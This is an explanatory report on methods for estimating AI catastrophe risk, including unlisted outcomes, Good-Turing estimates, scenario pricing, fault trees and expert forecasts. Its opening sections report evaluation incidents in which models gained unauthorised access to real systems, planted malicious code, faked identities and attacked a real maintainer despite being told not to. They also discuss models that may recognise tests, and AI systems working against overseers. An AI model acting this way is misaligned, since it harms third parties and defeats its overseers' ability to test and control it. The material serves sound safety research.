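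*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during its own tests. Anthropic had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which a model might have reached the internet. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

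The four incidents comprised seven runs, because one model had attacked the same target in four of them. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but six of the seven came from the original 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one in 23,500. Even that group includes runs in which the model never had a working connection. Both fractions are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 3,000 because they cover different mixtures of situations. Neither estimates what would happen if a model had an attack to carry out and found an open connection that it had been told it didn't have.

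AISI and Anthropic both built simulations to study that kind of situation. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic used a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action. These actions included faking an identity and deceiving someone, as well as planting malicious code.

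| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic used a broader definition, and its simulation included an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so higher figures are unsurprising. Still, the two rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Mythos 5 did worst of the four models in both tests, which makes the comparison between models more believable than any single percentage.

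The low figures for the newer models don't clearly show that those models are safer, either. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, although when asked afterwards it identified the purpose 45% of the time. The later Anthropic models were much more suspicious, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether they were safer or just better at noticing the test. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, suspicion may instead have raised the figure. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said its tool results were fabricated. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, never tried to deliver any, but it mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason, so its rate might not stay at zero with an easier target.

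Asking a model about an action is no substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the AISI incident with increasingly clear evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence became clearer, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every sample when left to continue the task. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

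AISI admits it had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It noticed the incident through its general security monitoring because it wasn't monitoring the test itself as it ran. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI then scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

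Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on practice tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it much more usable. It now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic has since added one, and thinks it likely that other gaps remain.

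## Outcomes that nobody has listed

Anthropic found a gap in its tests only after a model had misbehaved in a kind of situation the tests didn't cover. An assessor would like to know in advance how much probability to set aside for outcomes nobody has thought of. Probability theory doesn't provide this figure, because it starts from a list of possible outcomes.

### The "something else" entry

Suppose an assessor estimates a 20% chance that misuse will cause the year's first serious incident, a 10% chance that a malfunction will, and a 70% chance that there will be no serious incident. These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for an incident with any other cause. The obvious fix is to add an entry for "something else", give it perhaps 5%, and scale the others down.

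In a discussion that appeared in print in 1962 and online in 2015 as *The "catch-all" factor*, the statistician G. A. Barnard objected to Savage that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Savage answered that adding "something else" always completes the list, and that this works well enough if one can say in good faith that "something else" is improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can give one, because only a well-defined hypothesis gives a probability for the data.

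The missing number matters because Bayes' rule compares how probable each hypothesis made the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If she started with even odds, the odds that the kitchen is careless are now more than three million to one.

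But suppose she had also put 1% on "something else". If the unknown explanation made five positive results impossible, she can still be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. If it made them inevitable, the probability of a careless kitchen is only 1.6%. She has no basis for choosing any figure in this range, so putting 1% on "something else" leaves her conclusion almost completely open. She can still say that a careless kitchen is three million times as likely as a careful one. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore keep the comparisons between listed hypotheses and leave the weight of the catch-all entry unspecified. In their story, the inspector then thinks of a specific alternative, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

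The statistician Dennis Lindley saw no difficulty in this. He told Barnard that all probabilities are conditional on the hypotheses people have considered, and that if someone suggests a brilliant new one, "of course we bring it in". Barnard replied that probabilities based on different lists can't be compared. E. S. Pearson, another statistician at the discussion, suggested that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget this when they reach the answer. A developer that requires the total probability of serious harm to stay below 1% could easily make this mistake, because an assessor who lists ten harms will find the limit easier to meet than one who lists thirty.

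A person's choices can at least show how much weight they give to unlisted outcomes. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, point out that people can bet on whether an unlisted outcome will occur, since everyone will know afterwards whether it did. In their example, a patient chooses between an old medicine and a new one that has done better in trials. The patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to work and still take the old one, for fear of undiscovered side effects. Similarly, a developer might keep an older model in a hospital even though the new one scores better on every test. From choices like these, Karni and Vierø derive the probability the person assigns to an unknown outcome and a number for how good or bad they expect it to be. These numbers describe the person's worry, but they don't show whether the worry is justified.

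### When someone thinks of a new possibility

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add outcomes to the list. It moves probability between outcomes already listed, and an outcome that starts at zero probability stays at zero. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposed a rule for revising probabilities when the list grows.

They begin with the available acts and their possible outcomes. A state of the world specifies what each act would lead to, so two acts with two possible outcomes each give four states. If someone discovers a third outcome, there are nine. Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery doesn't change a person's preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. It follows that the old states keep their probabilities relative to one another, and that the new states take their share from all of them in proportion. If the assessor in the earlier example discovers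 a new kind of incident and gives it 10%, the others change like this:

| First serious incident of the year | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20% | 18% |
| Malfunction | 10% | 9% |
| No serious incident | 70% | 63% |
| The newly discovered kind | not listed | 10% |

Misuse is still twice as likely as a malfunction. But the rule doesn't determine the 10%, which is the figure the assessor most needs. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine anyone's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't help the assessor fill in the table.

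The rule also has to be applied carefully, because a discovery can change what the old evidence means. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model never fails and that it fails on 1 request in 1,000. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 0.005%. Then someone points out that an unsafe model might recognise tests and behave well in them. If the assessor would have given this possibility 5% before the tests, its probability is now about 9.5%, because such a model was certain to pass. The probabilities of the two original hypotheses keep their ratio, provided that the unsafe one means a model that can't recognise tests. But the total probability that the model is unsafe has risen about two thousandfold. An assessor who kept the old ratio between "safe" and "unsafe" would have left it at 0.005%.

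Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosen the rule by allowing a discovery to rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn's related rule also preserves the old ratios, but *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that it loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian will end up agreeing with the true hypothesis. The paper offers a modified version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

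A discovery can also change how much people think remains undiscovered. Karni and Vierø note that each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to explore, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions and raised many more. The discovery of emergent misalignment seems more like that of DNA's structure, because it gave researchers reason to suspect that other narrow kinds of training had effects nobody had looked for.

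### How often something new turns up

If incidents keep happening, a developer can use its record of them to roughly estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. Ecologists have the same problem when they have caught 1,000 butterflies and want to know the chance that the next will belong to a species they haven't caught yet. I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of butterflies caught. So if 12 of a developer's 1,000 recorded incidents are of kinds it has seen only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 1.2%.

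To see why, we can compare each incident with the other 999. Twelve of the 1,000 incidents are the only ones of their kind, so 1.2% would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If the next incident comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance of being new. If kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all incidents, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once among *n* incidents is the sum of *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing this by *n* gives the probability that an incident is of a kind absent from *n* − 1 others.

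The method is attractive here because it doesn't require a list of the missing kinds of incident. If the 1.2% is right, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the next 100 incidents will be of a new kind, and the developer should have staff ready to deal with it.

However, the estimate depends on how people sort the incidents into kinds. Anthropic's search of its transcripts found four incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is zero if all four count as one kind, and 100% if each counts as its own. With 1,000 incidents the estimates would differ less, but a developer can still lower its figure by using broader categories. The record also has to include the incidents that matter, and nobody is monitoring for harms they haven't thought of.

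The 1.2% estimate does not measure severity. Suppose one incident in 100,000 would be a catastrophe of a kind not yet seen. A record of 1,000 incidents would have a 99% chance of containing no example of it, and it would add only 0.001 percentage points to the true chance of a new kind. The estimate would therefore be practically the same whether or not the catastrophe was possible. The developer also cannot assume that the new kinds will be about as harmful as the old ones, since the worst harms may be missing from the record because they are rare.

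The method also assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is reasonable for butterflies in one forest over one summer. A developer that gives its model access to email has changed the source, and the old record doesn't show what the model will do with email. Copied incidents can also lower the estimate. If criminals repeat one successful fraud 9,000 times, the record grows to 10,000 incidents and the estimate falls to about 0.12%, even though as many new kinds may be appearing each month as before.

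### When the argument is wrong

Nobody can count events that are expected once in a billion years, so estimates of very small risks usually rest on a chain of reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is only the probability of a catastrophe if the reasoning is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

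P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

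A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers in medical journals would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They describe three ways an argument can fail. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The other two kinds of failure can come from an incomplete list of relevant factors. The model can leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7. Or the underlying theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old,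 before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that it contains a mistake. It did turn out to be flawed, because it relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not already destroyed the Earth, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. They corrected for it and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion.

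So the argument was flawed and its conclusion still seems to have been right. This is the weak point in applying the formula, because the answer depends heavily on how dangerous things are if the argument fails, and that is usually a guess. With a stated risk of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
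|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

"The argument is flawed" is another "something else" entry, and Barnard's question about the penny applies to it too. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what probability of disaster to assign if a safety argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) avoids that guess by using the chance of a flaw, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, as the main part of a ceiling on the risk from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The ceiling is valid, but it would be a poor estimate of the risk itself because it in effect treats disaster as certain if the argument is flawed.

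Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is one in a billion, an error is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. The same two guesses change a stated risk of 10% by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But arguments for the safety of an AI system often share assumptions. A developer might argue from the model's good behaviour in tests and from its harmless answers about its intentions, but both arguments could fail if the model recognises when it is being tested.

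Argument error covers some things that nobody has listed. If *X* is "the model contributes to an event that kills a million people", the second term includes every overlooked way for that to happen. Anyone who claims that a list of pathways to catastrophe is sufficient, as Anthropic does in its August 2026 risk report, should therefore count the chance that the list is incomplete as part of P(not *A*). But the formula doesn't cover a kind of harm that nobody has thought to define as *X*.

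### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Another approach is to make the list longer. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a routine for moving events out of the last group:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI.
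2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these figures with those for catastrophes that have happened, and publishes the story and the new total.
4. It writes another story and repeats the process.

In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in.

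The US government already runs an exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act that requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres north-east. The insurers have to estimate property damage, losses from interrupted business and claims from injured workers. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) called on the federal government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

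The precedent supports only part of the proposal. The insurers assume the Atlanta attack happens and estimate the damage, which they can do from their records of the buildings and workers they cover. The instructions don't require them to estimate how likely the attack is. Underwriters in Carpenter and colleagues' scheme would also have to estimate a frequency, and the terrorism exercise doesn't show that they can.

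The scheme uses a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. Catastrophes of a given type happen at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, and each causes a loss *Z*, which is *ξ* on average. The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from however many catastrophes occur:

*J* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

The expected loss per year is *λξ*, and its variance is *λ*(*ξ*² + *σ*²), where *σ*² is the variance of a single loss. For example, a catastrophe that happens once in 200 years and always costs $20 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year. The standard deviation is about $1.4 billion, because most years cost nothing and a few cost $20 billion.

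Carpenter and colleagues' process-knowable risk estimate adds up *λξ* for all the types of event that people have observed or imagined. For observed types, *λ* is the average number of past events per year, and *ξ* is their average cost. For imagined types, the underwriters supply both numbers.

They compare this with an analyst who writes no scenarios and counts each imagined risk only with probability *π*. On average, this analyst's total is too low by (1 − *π*)*λξ* for every imagined risk. If observed risks cost $300 million a year, imagined ones cost $400 million, and *π* is 25%, the analyst expects a loss of $400 million when the full estimate is $700 million. Carpenter and colleagues also show that if this analyst gradually gets better at noticing risks, the advantage of writing scenarios is greatest in the early rounds.

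Much of this advantage follows from how Carpenter and colleagues measure it. They define the analyst's error as the distance from the underwriters' figure, not from the true risk. If the underwriters' frequencies were ten times too high, an analyst who ignored them would appear to make a larger error but might be closer to the truth. To allow for the underwriters' mistakes, they add a random error to the size of the loss and assume that it averages zero. They don't add a similar error to the frequency, which is harder to estimate for something that has never happened.

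Adding up the scenarios is also difficult because they may overlap. The probability of a caesium bomb at that exact corner in Atlanta at that exact time is practically zero, so the underwriters have to treat the story as an example of a broader class, such as radioactive attacks on American cities. If another story describes a similar attack in Chicago, the total may count the same class twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that events can be added up only if they don't overlap, but they don't say which details of a story should define its class.

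### Whether vivid stories inflate the figures

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable but can make it more believable. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people that year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the second event can't be more likely, because it is one way for the first to happen.

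People underestimate the likelihood of things that are missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the diagram omitted several major causes, people should have judged "all other problems" much more likely, but they raised their estimates only a little. An assessor who writes no scenarios is therefore likely to underestimate unlisted harms, though writing vivid scenarios may lead them to overestimate the harms they describe.

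Carpenter and colleagues worry that a frightening story could lead a regulator to ban or delay a system without good reason. Their main safeguard is keeping the writers and underwriters separate, so that sceptical underwriters can give a dramatic story a frequency close to zero. Their mathematical argument for this assumes that the underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the catastrophes grow. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest events. Carpenter and colleagues accept that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, an analyst who ignored the story could do better.

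An agency could check for this by randomly assigning underwriters to read either the full story or one sentence describing the broader class it belongs to. If those who read the full story gave a higher frequency, the agency would know that the details had inflated the estimate. It could then use the figure for the broader class and keep the story for finding points where someone could have prevented the disaster, which doesn't require knowing the story's probability. In the subway story, for instance, someone could have noticed the terrorist's questions to the model.

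### What stays unimagined

Carpenter and colleagues leave events that nobody has imagined out of their estimate, reasoning that no analyst can detect them. This is reasonable when comparing two analysts, but a developer deciding whether to release a model faces those events too. A long list of scenarios may even make matters worse if it leads people to think that little is missing. Carpenter and colleagues mention this danger and note that an analyst who has written no scenarios might naively assume that the unknown risk is very large.

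The set of unimagined events may also not shrink with every new scenario, because new abilities and uses add to it. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an AI system working against its overseers might prefer harmful actions that they hadn't imagined and so weren't prepared to detect. They conclude that some scenarios should be kept secret from such systems, although secrecy would make the scenarios harder for people to share and improve.

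A developer could get a rough idea of how much its list is missing by having two teams write scenarios separately. Suppose one team produces 40 and the other 50, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 50 scenarios are half of the total, so there are about 100. The two teams have listed 70 between them, leaving about 30 unlisted. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. But the method counts only scenarios that such teams are capable of imagining, and it assumes that a scenario found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two teams with the same training and blind spots would produce very similar lists, and the developer would conclude that almost nothing was missing.

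## Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models

If a harm has never happened, an assessor can ask experts for the probability of the whole event, or break it into steps and estimate each one, which is called risk modelling. Risk modelling still relies on judgement, but people can check some of the individual estimates.

### From judgements to a figure

Most of the methods come from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers call them probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if a main pump and a backup pump both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If either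 failure alone were enough, the chance of losing cooling would be about 1 in 50.

An event tree works forwards from an initial mishap through each safety system that might contain it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building leaks 1 time in 10, the plant should release radioactivity about once in a million years.

Multiplying failure probabilities gives the wrong answer when failures have a shared cause. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood has disabled both pumps, the chance of losing cooling is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

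A Bayesian network can represent shared causes. It consists of variables, arrows showing which variables influence which, and a table of probabilities for each variable. For example, an assessor might think there is a 30% chance that a new model is highly skilled at hacking. If it is, an attacker using it has a 50% chance of completing each of two steps. If it isn't, the chance is 5% per step. Averaged over both cases, each step has an 18.5% chance of success. Multiplying the two averages gives a 3.4% chance of completing both steps, but the network gives 7.7%, because a model that helps with one step probably helps with the other.

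The network can also take in new evidence. Suppose the model passes a hacking test that 80% of highly skilled models and 20% of others would pass. The probability that it is highly skilled rises to 63%, and the chance that both steps succeed rises to 16%.

When there are no data for a risk model, experts supply the inputs. A facilitator asks each expert for a range as well as a best guess, and an analyst fits a probability distribution to the answers for each quantity. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is, provided the experts' ranges are right.

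### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose a developer wants to know how often criminals using its model will cause a long blackout. Its experts give these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of getting past the model's safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of then breaking into a power company's control system | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that a break-in causes a long blackout | 1% | 10% |
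| Resulting frequency of blackouts | once in 50,000 years | once in 5 years |

Each of the four inputs is uncertain by a factor of 10, so the result with every input at its high end is 10,000 times the result with every input at its low end. Either extreme is unlikely. If the experts are 90% sure of each range, the errors are independent, and each quantity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of simulated results runs from once in 5,000 years to once in 50 years, a factor of 100. The median is once in 500 years. The average frequency is higher, about once in 190 years, because a few very high results pull it up. A developer calculating expected losses should use the average.

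The narrower range depends on the errors being independent. If the experts have underestimated the model's general ability, they have probably underestimated the chance of success at several steps. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the 90% range would again cover a factor of 10,000.

Even if the developer tested its safeguards so thoroughly that it knew the second number exactly, the overall range would shrink only from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 54. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about what attackers and power companies do, which tests of the model can't measure.

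### Reactors and space shuttles

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

In 1978, a review group appointed by the Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study. The group approved of the general method but couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It thought the study had "greatly understated" the margins of error. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

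Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for less than a thousand reactor-years, so the study's figure implied a less than 5% chance of a core melting by then. One accident can't prove that the figure was too low, but it is some evidence that it was. The study was more accurate about which failures to worry about. It had found that small leaks and operator errors were more dangerous than the huge pipe break that had dominated safety planning, and the accident involved a stuck valve and confused operators.

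After the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

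By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimates were much closer to this rate than the managers' were, but even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. When NASA's analysts recalculated the risk using what they had since learned, they put it at about 1 in 10 for each of those flights.

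Both industries had a lot of data, including test records for pumps, valves and engines, and their designs changed slowly. Their estimates of total risk could still be wrong by a large factor. An AI developer should expect to do worse unless it has an advantage they lacked.

### What AI risk models lack

Jackson and Raman's paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some forms of loss of control. It finds no agreed method for modelling these risks, although the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" methods.

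Reactor engineers can specify most of the ways a plant might fail, but there is no comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, so a risk model has to cover a few scenarios out of a vast number. Workshop participants therefore thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound would still be useful for comparing safeguards, but a developer trying to show that its risk is below a limit needs an upper bound. The estimate may not even be a true lower bound, since experts may have overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included.

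The data for those scenarios are also poor. A test can show that a model can write malicious software, but not how often criminals will use it for that or how much damage they will do. Incident reports often don't record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI routinely, it also becomes harder to find out how many attacks would have succeeded without it, which is the baseline for measuring how much AI adds. Experts can fill some of these gaps with their judgement, but they need data to check it against.

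Analysts could add more detail to their risk models, but this quickly increases the number of possible correlations. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Most current risk models avoid the problem by assuming the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Their participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile with so little data, since it can make a result look more precise than it is. Most risk models also describe a single moment, even though attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

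The hardest problem is checking a risk model's overall estimate. Analysts can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop suggested more modest checks. Analysts can vary each input to see whether it matters to the result, and they can test individual steps, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers in a randomised trial. Either check could expose a bad risk model, but a model that passed both could still give the wrong overall estimate.

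Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Weather forecasters do this successfully, giving more weight to models with better track records. AI risk models have no track record, so the analyst would have to choose the weights by judgement. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they rely on the same experts or leave out the same scenarios. Agreement is more useful when several models give the same ranking of safeguards, because a developer can act on the ranking without knowing the size of the risk.

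### Two ways to build the model

The workshop paper compares two leading proposals, but its authors include developers of both, so it isn't an outside review. Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a scenario-based method in 2025. They start with specific kinds of attacker, target and method of attack, and use historical data to estimate the harm without AI. Experts then use a model's scores on particular tests to judge how it would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. A simulation combines these judgements.

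In 2026, Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a cyber threat crosses a limit at which regulators would act. The network represents the wider system in which attacks happen, including the defences.

| | Scenario-based method | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Particular attacks, step by step | Variables that influence the threat as a whole |
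| Typical result | Expected damage per year, with a range | Probability of crossing a risk threshold |
| Main strength | Shows which step of an attack to block | Shows how causes depend on one another |
| Main weakness | Leaves out attacks that nobody selected | Needs many probabilities that few data can supply |

The scenario method is easier to criticise constructively, because a security expert who thinks one step is harder than the model assumes can change that number and see the effect. The network handles shared causes better, but its tables can grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. Both methods need expert judgement. A developer could reasonably use scenarios to choose its safeguards and a network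 to check how correlations affect the total.

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have used language models to simulate them. The simulated experts' estimates can be consistent and close to those of human experts. Jackson and colleagues see this as promising but worry about circularity, because the models producing the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. Agreement between simulated and human experts also doesn't show that either group is right.

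### Forecasts of the whole event

Forecasters can also skip the steps and estimate the probability of the catastrophe directly. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars) tried for months to persuade one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind up to then.

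The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. A later study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

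More recent forecasts from the same institute are for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, rather than for extinction. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability over the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates from an expert panel surveyed in May and June 2026 and from four AI models asked a similar question on 10 September. The automated figure is the median of the four models' answers.

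| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | Expert panel | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The institute notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. This is a good reason to take AI forecasts seriously on similar questions, but a benchmark can only score forecasts whose outcomes are already known. The models also probably learned from many of the same documents, so their median may reflect a shared mistake.

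The automated forecast for the next 12 months was 0.01%. For the total to reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the yearly risk after that would have to average more than ten times as much. Most of the forecast risk therefore seems to come from future systems or future uses of AI. A developer can't treat a share of the 6% as the risk of releasing its present model.

### The dispute over Hubinger's figure

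In September 2026, after a colleague resigned with a warning about superintelligence, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His estimate for extinction is at least five times the expert panel's median for a much broader kind of catastrophe over a much longer period.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger also considered current risks low and presented his figure as the risk without proper safeguards. The sentence about the next decade omits that condition. The condition matters because someone who expects governments and companies to act could think extinction is 30% likely without safeguards but 5% likely overall.

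Several critics objected to giving any number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public would take Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the practice of making up a number to avoid thinking through a complicated question. P(doom) is the popular name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually extinction.

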